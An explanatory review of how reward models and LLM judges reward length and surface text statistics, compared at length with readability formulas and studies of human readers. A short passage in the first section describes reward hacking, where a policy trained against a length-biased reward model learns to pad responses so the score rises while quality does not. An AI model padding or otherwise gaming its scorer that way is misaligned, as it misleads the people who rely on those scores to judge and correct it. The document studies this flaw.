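# Length, sentence complexity and reading level as hidden proxies in reward models and LLM judges

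## Reward models, LLM judges and readability formulas

Developers of language models need to grade far more text than people can read, so they leave most of the grading to other models. A reward model is a language model trained on human or AI preferences to give any response a single number. Developers use that number to train other models or to select among their outputs. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a response or to choose the better of two. The word "scorer" covers both. Scorers are meant to measure quality, which roughly means whether a text is correct, clear and useful. But part of the score often reflects features that a short program could compute without understanding the text, such as word count, sentence length or reading level. These features are called text statistics, and a statistic that stands in for quality is a proxy.

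In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems: a wrong one, a correct one, and a padded version of the correct one. The correct answers averaged about 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the padded ones 477. An older reward model, which the open-source project OpenAssistant had built on the DeBERTa language model, scored the correct answer above the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. When the padded version replaced the plain correct answer, the figure rose to 83.7%. The model's scores did not separate correct from wrong answers on these problems, but they appeared to when the correct answer was also much longer.

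Length bias is a scorer's preference for longer or shorter responses beyond what their content justifies. Some scorers unexpectedly favor shorter ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B, a newer reward model in the same test, picked the correct answer 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was padded. Its developers had curated their training data to counter a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an automated scoring system, built on a language model, in which pasting a response in twice lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, though a human marker might well have lowered the score too.

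Rewarding the padding in that last case would be correct if readers liked it too, so scorers need to be compared with people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how four reward models and paid annotators judged longer and shorter versions of the same answers. The reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of cases and the annotators in 33.7%.

### Learning a reward from preference pairs

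The raw material of a reward model is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label that marks one of them as preferred. The label may come from a person or from another model. To turn many such choices into a scale, developers mostly use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

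Here r is the reward, the single number the model assigns to a response, and p is the probability that the chosen response wins the comparison. When the two rewards are equal, p is 0.5. When the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, p is about 0.73, and when it is higher by 3, p is about 0.95. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise p across the dataset by minimizing the average of −log p.

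In this procedure, any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it reflects quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set and found that, where only one answer was in list form, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model could detect only that feature. It would reach the lowest loss on those pairs by giving every list a bonus b such that σ(b) = 0.655, so b = ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. It would then give the same bonus to every list it scored, including bad ones. The same reasoning applies to length, except that the bonus grows with the word count.

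A real reward model uses many features, and the bonus for a list would disappear if the other features already captured everything the list could add to the prediction. But a list is easier to detect than correctness, so some of the bonus usually remains. The annotators' reasons for their choices don't affect the fit. They may have picked the longer answer because it explained more, or because they were in a hurry and mistook length for effort.

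Sometimes the label is plainly wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces a case in which a correct "no" to a yes-or-no question has a reference score of 2, while a jumble of unrelated text has a 4. One example doesn't show how common the error is, but a model that fits its labels will fit the wrong ones too.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this across whole datasets. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, so they could compare its accuracy on a pair when that pair was in the training data and when it was held out. On held-out pairs, the models relied on simple differences and gave higher rewards to longer and more complex responses. Pairs in which people had chosen the shorter response were harder to get right unless the model had trained on them, so the models had in effect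 learned a rule about length and memorized the exceptions. As the researchers acknowledge, these are associations rather than a causal test, but they fit what one would expect from the loss function.

### Prompting a language model to judge

An LLM judge needs no training on preference pairs for the task. The user gives it an instruction and the text to judge, and it returns a verdict. *ConCISE* (2025), a paper on measuring conciseness, includes prompts in two common formats. One defines conciseness and asks for a score from 0 to 10. The other gives the same definition with a question and two answers, and asks which answer is more concise. In the pairwise prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, the judge could choose either response or declare a tie, and then had to justify its verdict briefly. Because the justification comes after the verdict, it is weak evidence of how the judge reached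 it. Researchers who compare whole models this way combine the verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins.

A rubric is more elaborate, with several scales and a written description of each level. In the rubric of *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), helpfulness runs from 0, for a response that misses the essence of the request, to 4, for one that is fully in its spirit. A separate verbosity scale runs from succinct to verbose, with a reminder that an incorrect answer can still be succinct. Giving length its own scale is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that length stays out of the helpfulness score, so one still has to test for that.

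LLM judges may have the same problem even though they were not trained on the pairs they compare, because the language model behind a judge has usually gone through preference training. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges, length and vagueness were the features on which the models' verdicts differed most from people's.

### Selecting and training with a score

A biased score does more damage when developers act on it than when they only read it. The simplest way to act on it is best-of-N, in which developers sample N responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model that writes the responses, but it does change which responses people see or which ones go into the next round of training data. A larger N gives more chances to find a response that the scorer overrates.

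In *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, a reward model scored five candidate responses for each of 5,000 prompts. The longest candidate received the highest score 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems fair, but these figures cannot show how much of the excess over chance was bias and how much came from longer answers being better.

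Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the writer. The language model in training, called the policy, produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After many thousands of rounds the policy may write quite differently from the model it started as. That is a problem for the reward model, which learned from a limited range of texts and has to extrapolate outside it. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a standard form, the quantity to maximize is the average of

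r(response) − β × log( π(response) / π₀(response) )

where π is the probability that the policy gives the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has come to favor a response that the starting model would rarely have written, the logarithm is large and the response loses part of its reward. With a high β the policy stays close to where it began.

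The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of direction. It is the same for a shift toward padding as for an equally large shift toward accuracy, so training tends to favor whichever raises the reward more for a given amount of drift. If the reward includes a bonus for length, writing more is likely to raise the reward with less drift. Researchers call the result reward hacking, in which the score rises but what it was supposed to measure does not.

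### Three readability formulas

Educators openly made a similar substitution a century ago. A readability formula is an equation that turns a few text statistics into a difficulty score or a grade level. Bertha Lively and Sidney Pressey published the first in 1923 because they worried that junior high school science textbooks contained too many technical words. Applying it to a book by hand took three hours, and later researchers looked for quicker counts.

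The best known of these successors is Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English. Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, introduced the Reading Ease score for adult reading matter:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words/sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables/word)

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text. Flesch's *How to Write Plain English* sets the minimum for plain English at 60. Comics averaged 92 in his samples, *Reader's Digest* 65, *Time* 52 and the *Wall Street Journal* 43.

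Counting syllables turned out to be a weak point. Smith and Senter (1967), in *Automated Readability Index*, asked 65 college students to count the syllables in a passage that contained 169. The counts averaged about 161, with a standard deviation of 17.5, and when the class repeated the exercise two weeks later the two sets of counts correlated at only 0.38. Smith and Senter were working on a fast check for Air Force manuals and similar documents, so they dropped syllables and attached three counters to an electric typewriter, for keystrokes, words and sentences. They then fitted the weights to 24 schoolbooks from Cincinnati, ranging from primers to the seventh grade:

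Automated Readability Index (grade form) = 0.50 × (words/sentence) + 4.71 × (strokes/word) − 21.43

The third formula came from the Navy, whose enlisted personnel read at about the ninth- or tenth-grade level while their manuals were a good deal harder. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation Of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 sailors on passages from training manuals with every fifth word left blank. A passage received the grade level at which half of the readers could fill in at least 35% of the blanks. Regression on those grades produced what people now call the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

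Grade = 0.39 × (words/sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables/word) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, accurate by the Navy team's own estimate to within about one grade.

All three equations use only sentence length and word length, so they ignore meaning and word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence leaves all three scores unchanged. A manual that mistakenly told a sailor to decrease the pressure instead of increasing it would keep the same grade, because "decrease" and "increase" have the same number of letters and syllables. Kincaid and colleagues instructed typists, in capital letters, that "only the counting is important," and Smith and Senter noted that the typist need not worry about spelling.

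### Prediction and optimization

The formulas can still be useful even though they ignore meaning. Authors who write for young readers tend to use short words and sentences, pick simpler subjects and explain more. As long as these habits go together, the counts also reflect the difficulty of the subject and the amount of explanation. G. Harry McLaughlin, who devised another readability formula in 1969, held that the variables in a prediction formula need no direct causal connection with what they predict. *Readability Scores Pt 2* (2022), a blog post that quotes him, agrees but rightly adds that someone who uses the score to improve a text does need a causal connection.

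A manual with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 9.9. If an editor splits every sentence in half without changing the words, the grade falls to 6.0 and Reading Ease rises from about 60 to 70. Some of those splits may help the reader, while others will separate a claim from its reason, but both improve the score equally. Kincaid and colleagues remarked that cutting sentences in two is easy when a formula counts sentence length, and that word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. They still kept sentence length because it made the predictions better.

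Later critics made the causal point their main objection. Anderson and Davison (1986) traced the formulas' problems to treating hard words and long sentences as the direct cause of difficulty. An essay on teaching business writing, *readability is a four letter word*, argues that sentence and word length correlate with difficulty without causing it, and so do not help writers produce readable documents. That may be too strong, since some sentences are surely hard because they are long. But the objection still holds, because a writer can change these measures without changing the difficulty.

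So a text statistic can predict quality in texts that weren't written to score well on it, and stop predicting quality once people write or select texts for it. The same distinction applies to reward models and judges. Accuracy on a fixed collection of preference pairs measures prediction, and a scorer that relies on length may do well there. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning optimize for the score, which can weaken the correlation between length and quality. Unlike in a readability formula, the proxy in a reward model is hidden. Anyone can read the weight of 0.39 in the Flesch–Kincaid formula and see how to exploit it, but researchers have to infer how much weight a reward model with eight billion parameters gives to length.

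Researchers have studied these proxies in several ways, which address different questions. Correlation studies can show which text statistics go along with scores, or with readers' understanding, in existing texts, but not whether a scorer responds to the statistic itself or to something that accompanies it. To test that, researchers use rewritten pairs, two versions of one response that differ in a chosen surface feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. They also examine the internals and training data of reward models to find where such a dependence is located and how it arose. The effects of optimization can be seen in experiments that train a policy with a statistic as the reward, and in systems in public use, where writers and companies have had their own reasons to raise a score. Mathematical results address the narrower problem of what optimization does to a reward after a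 developer has removed one bias and left the others in place.

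## Correlation studies: what text statistics predict about readers and about scores

Correlation studies compare a text statistic, such as words per sentence, with how well people understood a text, how easy they found it or what score a model gave it. The usual measure, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Readability researchers have used this method since the 1920s, and the mistakes their critics found are easy to repeat with reward models and LLM judges.

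### Fitting a formula to readers

In 1928 Vogel and Washburne published one of the earliest readability formulas. They began with 700 books that 37,000 children had named as ones they liked. The children had also taken a standard reading test, so Vogel and Washburne could give each book the average score of the children who had read and liked it. They then counted features of the books and used regression, which finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, reproduce the result:

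Reading score = 0.085 × (different words) + 0.101 × (prepositions) + 0.604 × (uncommon words) − 0.411 × (clauses) + 17.43

The word counts came from a sample of 1,000 words and the clause count from 75 sentences. Uncommon words were those missing from a list of the 10,000 most frequent ones. The minus sign on the clause count is odd, and would make more sense if the formula counted simple sentences instead. The predicted scores correlated with the books' actual averages at 0.85, so the formula accounted for about 72% of the variation in those averages.

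Anderson and Davison criticized readability formulas, but they call this one a considerable advance for its time. They also note that the books were not school texts edited to fit a grade, or short passages written for a test. But a child who liked a book had not necessarily understood all of it, and good readers may simply like different subjects from weaker readers. Later researchers mostly fitted their formulas to comprehension instead. Typically a student passed by answering at least half of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, or by correctly filling in at least 30% of the blanks in a test like the Navy's.

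### Averages and wide ranges

Anderson and Davison's main statistical objection was that researchers had predicted averages for whole grades, while teachers and librarians choose books for individual children. A group with reading levels from second to sixth grade may average fourth grade, but a fourth-grade text will not suit every child in it. Bruce, Rubin and Starr had made a similar criticism of the formulas in 1981.

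Averaging also makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Suppose that a formula explains a share s of the variation in individual readers' results, and that the rest comes from differences between readers that have nothing to do with the text. Averaging over n readers divides this remainder by n, so the share explained becomes

s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.10 and n = 36, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.025), or 0.80. A formula that explains 10% of the variation among individuals would therefore explain 80% of the variation among averages of 36 readers. Anderson and Davison wrote that they would not be surprised if the best formulas explained 10% of the variation in individual scores instead of 80% of the variation in grade averages. This was a guess, since by their account nobody had yet done the analysis.

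How much a readability formula explains also depends on how widely the texts vary in difficulty. In 1966 Bormuth tested a formula on passages of very different difficulty and explained 80 to 85% of the variation in students' results. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated the study in 1975 with seventh graders and texts suitable for them, the figure was 20 to 40%. The narrower range could account for this drop even if the formula's errors did not grow. At 80%, the explained variation is four times as large as the unexplained. If the texts then span a third of the original range of difficulty, the explained variation shrinks to a ninth while the unexplained part stays the same, so the explained share falls to (4/9) / (4/9 + 1), or about 31%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a seventh-grade teacher, who chooses among texts suitable for that grade.

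Both effects can mislead people who study scorers. The correlation between reward and response length may be far higher when researchers compare language models by their averages than when they compare single responses. A dataset that mixes one-line answers with long essays will also make length look more important than it is between two answers to the same prompt.

### Which readers find long words hard

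A regression formula gives each feature one weight for all readers. Anderson and Davison doubted that any single weight could be right, and word length was their best example. Nagy and Anderson had estimated that printed school English contains about 240,000 different words, and that 139,000 of them are derivatives or compounds that a reader can work out from their parts. Most long, rare words are of this kind. "Unladylike" occurred twice in a collection of five million words and "girlish" did not occur at all, but neither is hard for a child who knows "lady" and "girl".

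Anderson and Davison therefore conjectured that such words trouble mainly the children who have difficulty splitting a word into useful parts. Some evidence came from a test in which fifth graders ticked the words they knew on a list that also contained invented ones. The best quarter of readers ticked only 6.4% of the invented words on average, but 70% of these readers ticked "loyalment". They were evidently good at building a meaning from a stem and a suffix. If the conjecture is right, word length helps predict difficulty for weak readers but is of little use for strong ones, and grade averages hide the difference.

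A child cannot work out the meaning of words like "buffoon" and "tort", but even for these words, the evidence that they make a text harder to understand was weak. Several studies taught children the difficult words in a text beforehand and found no clear gain in comprehension.

Jeanne Chall and George Klare, who wrote the standard surveys of the field, accepted much of this. Both reported that simpler words and sentences do not consistently improve comprehension, and warned about the limits of the formulas. They still held that vocabulary and sentence complexity account for much of the difference in how well people understand texts. Anderson and Davison answered that publishers had ignored the warnings, which are easy to overlook when a formula has "the immense lure of statistical correlation behind it."

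Chall and Klare's defense is reasonable for sorting a wide range of books for a large population. It is much less helpful for choosing between two texts on the same subject for the same reader, which is what a scorer has to do with a preference pair.

### Testing readability measures against people

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared readability formulas and LLM judges with people's ratings of reading ease, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, the most popular measure in research on plain-language summaries, correlated with the ratings at only 0.16, with its sign changed so that higher means easier. The best of the eight formulas, Dale–Chall, which relies on a list of familiar words, reached 0.37. Five open language models, prompted to use their own judgment and avoid readability formulas,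 reached 0.45 to 0.56. The researchers had picked that prompt as the best of three on the same summaries, so the models' figures may be slightly too high, but the gap is large.

The formulas went wrong on a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Most of them put it at college level or above, but people gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5. The summary explained that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease and said why the scientists wanted a new test. A formula that counts syllables treats "respiratory" as difficult and doesn't account for these explanations.

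*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 readability measures on five English datasets. It ranked the measures on each dataset by how strongly they correlated with the human labels, then averaged the ranks. Three versions of an LLM judge, all using Llama 3.3 70B, had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6, and the two Flesch formulas averaged 11.6 and 11.8.

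However, some of the human labels in this comparison record the level a text was written for, not how readers judged it. In one dataset the label is the school grade the material was intended for, and in another it is the level a science writer was aiming at. A judge could do well on these by recognizing that a topic belongs to tenth-grade chemistry, whether or not the text explains it clearly. People rely on topic too. When Belem and colleagues reviewed the reasons annotators gave for 90 of their labels, wording was the most common, but annotators often justified a high school or graduate label by where the topic comes up in the curriculum.

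In the same study, the correlation between word count and the level that people assigned depended on who wrote the texts. It was 0.46 for explanations by GPT-4 and 0.15 for a smaller set that people had compiled by hand. Belem and colleagues attribute the pattern in GPT-4's texts to a length bias in the generated explanations. Anyone who fitted a formula only to GPT-4's texts would have concluded that word count is a good measure of difficulty.

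### Reading times

In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) measured reading directly, using the eye movements of 638 adults as they read *Guardian* articles. Ratings and grade levels, by contrast, are judgments about a text made after reading it or without a reader. The participants included both native speakers and learners of English. Each of them read some paragraphs in the original version and others in a version simplified by language teachers, and about 106 people read each version of a paragraph.

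For each paragraph the researchers took the difference in readability score between the two versions and the difference in how people read them, for example in the time they spent per word. They then correlated the two differences:

r( score(original) − score(simplified), time(original) − time(simplified) )

Comparing two versions with largely the same content removes most of the influence of the topic. Simplification shortened the average sentence from 20.8 to 16.9 words and reduced reading time per word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 for learners. But neither the formulas nor the ratings from six LLMs, including GPT-5, predicted well where the gains would be larger. Newer methods did not do systematically better than older ones.

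The researchers also correlated scores with reading measures across different texts, without controlling for content. Most of the readability measures then did better, especially the traditional formulas. Some of their apparent success must therefore come from the subject of a text, which affects both word counts and reading times. This is direct evidence of the confounding that Anderson and Davison worried about.

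The range problem, here the small difference between two versions of a news paragraph, alone does not explain the poor results, because average word length did fairly well on the same pairs. The best predictor overall was surprisal. A word's surprisal is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that a language model gives the word in its context, so an expected word has a low surprisal. The study covers only adults reading news, and the results may differ for children.

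LLM judges match the labels people give to texts better than the Flesch formulas do, but there is no good evidence that they better predict how easily adults read those texts. When a judge and a formula disagree about a text, the judge is not necessarily right.

### Reward models on unfamiliar pairs

Studies of scorers use the same statistics to predict scores instead of readers' responses. Verhoeven and colleagues, whose 25 retrained reward models had learned a rule about length and memorized the exceptions, also investigated which features make up that rule. They used two datasets of human preferences. In PRISM, people from 38 countries compared responses from 21 language models. In COMMUNITY, one model wrote all the responses.

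For each preference pair, the researchers computed 84 features of each response, such as politeness, emotion and compliance with the request, and subtracted the rejected response's values from the chosen one's. They group nine of the features as "complexity", a slightly misleading name because the group includes the number of words and sentences as well as words per sentence and syllables per word. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the differences how likely a reward model was to rank the pair correctly, and used SHAP, a standard method, to divide each prediction among the features.

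The complexity group shifted a reward model's predictions about twice as much for pairs the model had not trained on as for pairs it had. The average shift was 0.36 for unseen pairs and 0.15 for training pairs in PRISM, and 0.20 and 0.10 in COMMUNITY. Verhoeven and colleagues call this the overgeneralization of simple rules.

The results for single features are less clear. The number in the table is the average size of a feature's effect on the prediction for unfamiliar pairs. A plus sign means that reward models tended to do better when the human-preferred response had more of the feature, which suggests that the models favor that feature.

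| Feature | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | 0.16 (+) | 0.05 (−) |
| Number of words | 0.07 (+) | 0.07 (+) |
| Number of sentences | 0.07 (+) | 0.06 (−) |
| Syllables per word | 0.06 (+) | 0.04 (−) |
| Words per sentence | 0.04 (+) | 0.09 (−) |

In PRISM, the number of different words is the strongest predictor by a wide margin. The researchers counted different words across the whole response, so the count mostly rises with length, whereas Vogel and Washburne measured variety by counting them in a sample of fixed size. The share of words that were different had a negative sign, which is consistent with an effect of length because words recur more in longer texts. Words per sentence added little.

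In COMMUNITY, words per sentence had the largest effect in the group, but in the opposite direction from PRISM, with reward models doing better when the chosen response had shorter sentences. Syllables per word also changed sign, and the number of words was the only feature in the table that kept the same sign in both datasets. One possible reason is that many COMMUNITY pairs compare a list with continuous prose, which changes the sentence count without making the language simpler. Another is that sentence length helps identify which model wrote a PRISM response. Which model wrote the response was the strongest predictor in PRISM, but it cannot matter in COMMUNITY.

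The evidence from this study is therefore fairly good for length and poor for complex sentences. Even the length result needs some caution, because the complexity group by itself explained only about 1% of the variation or less in both datasets and has an effect mainly in combination with other features. The reward models were also small, with one billion parameters, although a partial replication on PRISM with three-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

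### ChatGPT and research quality

The best evidence that an LLM judge may favor long sentences comes from the assessment of scientific papers. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) used 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT was given the human assessors' instructions and scored each article from 1 to 4 based on its title and abstract. The researchers averaged repeated scores from three versions of the model.

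In a sample of 500 articles in clinical medicine, words per sentence correlated with ChatGPT's scores at 0.306 and with expert scores at 0.150. The correlations were 0.233 and 0.071 in public health, and 0.208 and 0.075 in psychology. In biological sciences, both were close to zero. Across the full dataset, ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores to abstracts with a higher Flesch–Kincaid grade level in 23 of 34 fields, and the experts did so in 9.

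The expert scores are only rough measures of each article's quality. No scores for individual articles survive from the assessment, so for the full dataset Kousha and Thelwall gave every article the average score of the department that had submitted it. For the samples of 500, the expert scores are Thelwall's own estimates. One person's estimates are likely to contain more random error than an average over many requests to ChatGPT, and random error pulls a correlation toward zero. Part of the gap could therefore appear even if ChatGPT and the expert valued long sentences equally.

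A rough calculation shows how much error this would take. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of a measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that is not error. If ChatGPT's averages had no error, the expert scores would need a reliability of (0.150/0.306)², or 0.24, for the correlation to fall from 0.306 to 0.150. In public health the figure would be 0.09. An experienced assessor's scores are unlikely to be more than 90% noise, so error probably does not explain the whole gap. Error also does not easily explain a result from the humanities. In modern languages, departmental scores fell as sentences got longer (a correlation of −0.198), while ChatGPT's scores showed little or no relationship. Error in the expert scores could weaken a correlation but should not create one.

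Even so, ChatGPT may not be rewarding long sentences themselves. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that it may have seen many poor manuscripts in plain language and learned to associate plain language with poor quality. But long sentences in a medical abstract may also contain details of the method that are relevant to the quality of the research. ChatGPT had only the abstract, while the official assessors could consult the article. A scorer with less direct evidence of quality has good reason to rely more on indirect signs, which would produce a higher correlation even if complexity itself did not raise its scores.

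Abstract length followed a different pattern. Longer abstracts received higher scores from ChatGPT in 22 fields and lower scores in 7. The correlation was 0.218 in history and −0.311 in clinical medicine, where many journals set strict word limits and prescribe the headings. Abstracts are probably a poor test for length bias because their length depends so much on the journal's rules. But the result shows that a correlation with length in one kind of text may not hold in another.

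### Judging readability and rewarding useful reasoning

ChatGPT's task in that study was to judge research quality. LLM judges behave differently when asked about readability. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) analyzed 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Between 1987 and 2024, the average Flesch Reading Ease of the abstracts fell from about 24 to about 13, and all 15 readability formulas tested showed that the abstracts had become harder to read. But readability ratings from six open language models stayed roughly level until 2022 and then rose.

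Rangarajan and Krishnan conclude that LLM judges give too little weight to long words and sentences, and respond to the surface fluency of AI-assisted text. This could be true, and the timing fits, but the comparison includes no human ratings of the abstracts, so it cannot show which measure is wrong. An abstract that uses more technical terms and explains them well would get a worse Reading Ease score but might still be easier to follow. The paper presents the result as a replication of Cachola and colleagues, but they found that LLM ratings agreed with people better than the formulas did.

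The disagreement rules out the idea that a language model's readability rating simply reproduces a readability formula. It does not conflict with Kousha and Thelwall's result, because a judge can find a complicated abstract readable and also take it as a sign of good research. The wording of the prompt matters, and a correlation for one question is little evidence about another.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) looked for a correlation between reward-model scores and a measure closer to real usefulness. Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. The researchers gave weaker models the opening part of a trace and let them finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts and averaged the weaker models' accuracy over all of them. A high average means that a trace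 helps a weaker model throughout, not only at the end, where the answer appears.

They compared this measure with the scores of three reward models, one of which rates reasoning step by step. On 1,761 problems that all twelve reasoning models had solved, the correlations for individual traces were between −0.09 and 0.02, so among correct solutions the reward was practically unrelated to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model.

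When Roytburg and colleagues compared averages for each model and dataset across all problems, the two general reward models showed correlations of about −0.3. The correlations shrank to about −0.08 on the problems that every model had solved. The researchers infer that differences in accuracy produced the stronger correlations, since more accurate models tended to write less helpful traces. Without this check, someone could have concluded that reward models penalize clear reasoning.

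The study used weaker models as a stand-in for readers and did not test people. Reward models are also trained mostly on finished answers, so reasoning traces may be unlike their training data. The result suggests that one kind of quality is missing from the reward, but it does not identify a text statistic that has taken its place.

### Equal correlations with different causes

Suppose quality and length correlate at 0.3 in some collection of responses. A scorer that measures quality perfectly will then correlate with length at 0.3, and so can a scorer that ignores quality and adds a modest bonus for length to a lot of random noise. The first scorer's correlation with quality is 1, while the second's is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A developer who used them for best-of-N would get better responses from the first and mostly longer ones from the second.

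The obvious remedy is to measure quality separately and hold it constant. The trouble is that the measurements usually come from human ratings, which are imperfect. Take the perfect scorer again, and suppose that human ratings correlate with true quality at 0.7 and that their errors have nothing to do with length. The ratings will then correlate with length at 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the scorer already looks more sensitive to length than people are. The standard formula for the correlation between score and length with the ratings held constant gives

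(0.30 − 0.70 × 0.21) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.21²)) ≈ 0.22

An analyst could easily mistake this leftover correlation for length bias, although the scorer has none. The correlation comes entirely from the part of quality that the ratings missed. Conversely, if the raters themselves favor long answers, holding their ratings constant will hide some of the scorer's bias.

Longer responses also tend to win in preference datasets and in public votes on chatbots, and these correlations have the same ambiguity. But researchers have also tested length directly. When Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to math problems, an older reward model ranked them above wrong answers far more often. The padding did not make the answers more correct, so quality cannot explain the change in that case.

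The evidence on sentence complexity is much weaker. The correlation changes sign between Verhoeven and colleagues' two datasets, and the clearest comparison with an expert depends on one person's estimates. Grade level adds little because it is a weighted sum of sentence length and word length, and a correlation with the sum does not show which one is responsible. To test whether ChatGPT rewards long sentences, a researcher would need pairs of abstracts rewritten to differ only in where the sentences end.

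## Rewriting experiments: changing the surface while keeping the content

Readability researchers tested rewritten texts on schoolchildren and adults decades before anyone tried the method on reward models. They had difficulty changing only the wording, because the form of a sentence often carries part of its meaning, and this problem remains.

### Splitting a sentence

The sentence "The lights went off because I moved the switch" has nine words and ten syllables, so its Flesch–Kincaid grade is

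0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × (10/9) − 15.59 ≈ 1.0

An editor who wants a lower grade can turn it into "I moved the switch. The lights went off." That makes two sentences of four words, all with one syllable:

0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 ≈ −2.2

The grade has fallen by more than three, and the text no longer states the cause. Most readers will probably guess it, but Anderson and Davison, who discuss this example, point out that the two short sentences also fit a story in which the lights went off first and the speaker moved the switch to turn them back on. In their other example, a speaker suggests filling the bird feeder and adds that the cat hasn't been active lately. Without a connecting word, readers can't tell whether the speaker wants to get the cat moving or thinks the birds are now safe.

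Experiments with readers have had similar results. In three studies that Anderson and Davison review, a connecting word such as "because" made text easier even though it made the sentences longer. Pearson (1974–75) found that children preferred sentences joined by such a word to a series of short ones, and understood them better. Irwin (1980) got a similar result for fifth graders and college students reading longer texts in which cause and effect could be confused. Irwin and Pulver (1984) found that the connecting word helped fifth and eighth graders regardless of how well they read.

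Irwin and Pulver also compared sentences that had the same words in a different order. One version began "Because Mexico allowed slavery" and then said that many Americans had moved there with their slaves, while the other put the reason last. Both versions have the same readability grade, but third and fifth graders found the first harder, although the experimenters had expected that putting the cause before the effect would help. This is possibly because a reader has to hold the opening clause in memory until the main clause arrives. In another study, adults read sentences like "It bothers Mary that people look at him strangely" faster than ones like "That people look at him strangely bothers Mary," although the first kind is one word longer. Sentence structure can make a text hard to read, but sentence length is a poor measure of that structure.

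Shorter sentences may still help weak readers. In an unpublished study by Davison, Wilson and Hermon, all but the bottom third of seventh-grade readers understood texts with long sentences as well as texts with short ones. Irwin and Pulver found no such difference between good and poor readers, so the question was open when Anderson and Davison wrote in 1986.

### Revising whole texts

Charrow and Charrow (1979) made two sets of revisions to the instructions that judges read to juries. The first set used simpler words and shorter sentences, which improved the readability scores, but adults remembered these versions no better than the originals, and in some cases worse. The second set cut distracting phrases and matched the structure of each sentence to its content. Adults remembered and paraphrased these versions significantly better, although the readability scores hardly changed.

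One sentence from the second set shows that a readability formula can miss a change in wording. The original defines contributory negligence as something that must "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury." The revision says the plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury." Both full sentences have 17 words and, by a dictionary count, 32 syllables, so both have a Flesch–Kincaid grade of about 13.

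A revision can help readers even when it raises the text's grade level. Beck, McKeown and colleagues (1984) took two stories from school readers, replaced unclear pronouns, explained ideas that children might not know and spelled out how the events were connected. The revised text was one grade harder on the Fry scale, another readability measure, but both skilled and less skilled third graders remembered the central parts of the stories better.

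Freebody and Anderson (1983) changed the vocabulary instead. In nine social studies texts for sixth graders, they replaced one-sixth or one-third of the content words with harder synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind" and "flora" for "plants." Across this and three similar experiments, vocabulary difficulty accounted for an average of 4% of the variation in comprehension. In a simple comparison of two equal groups of readers, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which a teacher might well care about, although it took many hard words to produce.

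There is also evidence that simpler wording helps. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that people read simplified *Guardian* articles faster. But the teachers who simplified the articles could use their own judgment about what was difficult, and faster reading doesn't necessarily mean better comprehension. Teaching children the hard words in a text can also work if the teaching is thorough. After Isabel Beck's group gave fourth graders 75 half-hour lessons on 108 words, the children better understood texts containing many of those words.

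Anderson and Davison were critics of readability formulas, and a defender might have chosen other studies. Still, the results they report fit the view that rewriting helps when it removes something that was confusing the reader, and that a lower reading grade level is weak evidence that it has done so.

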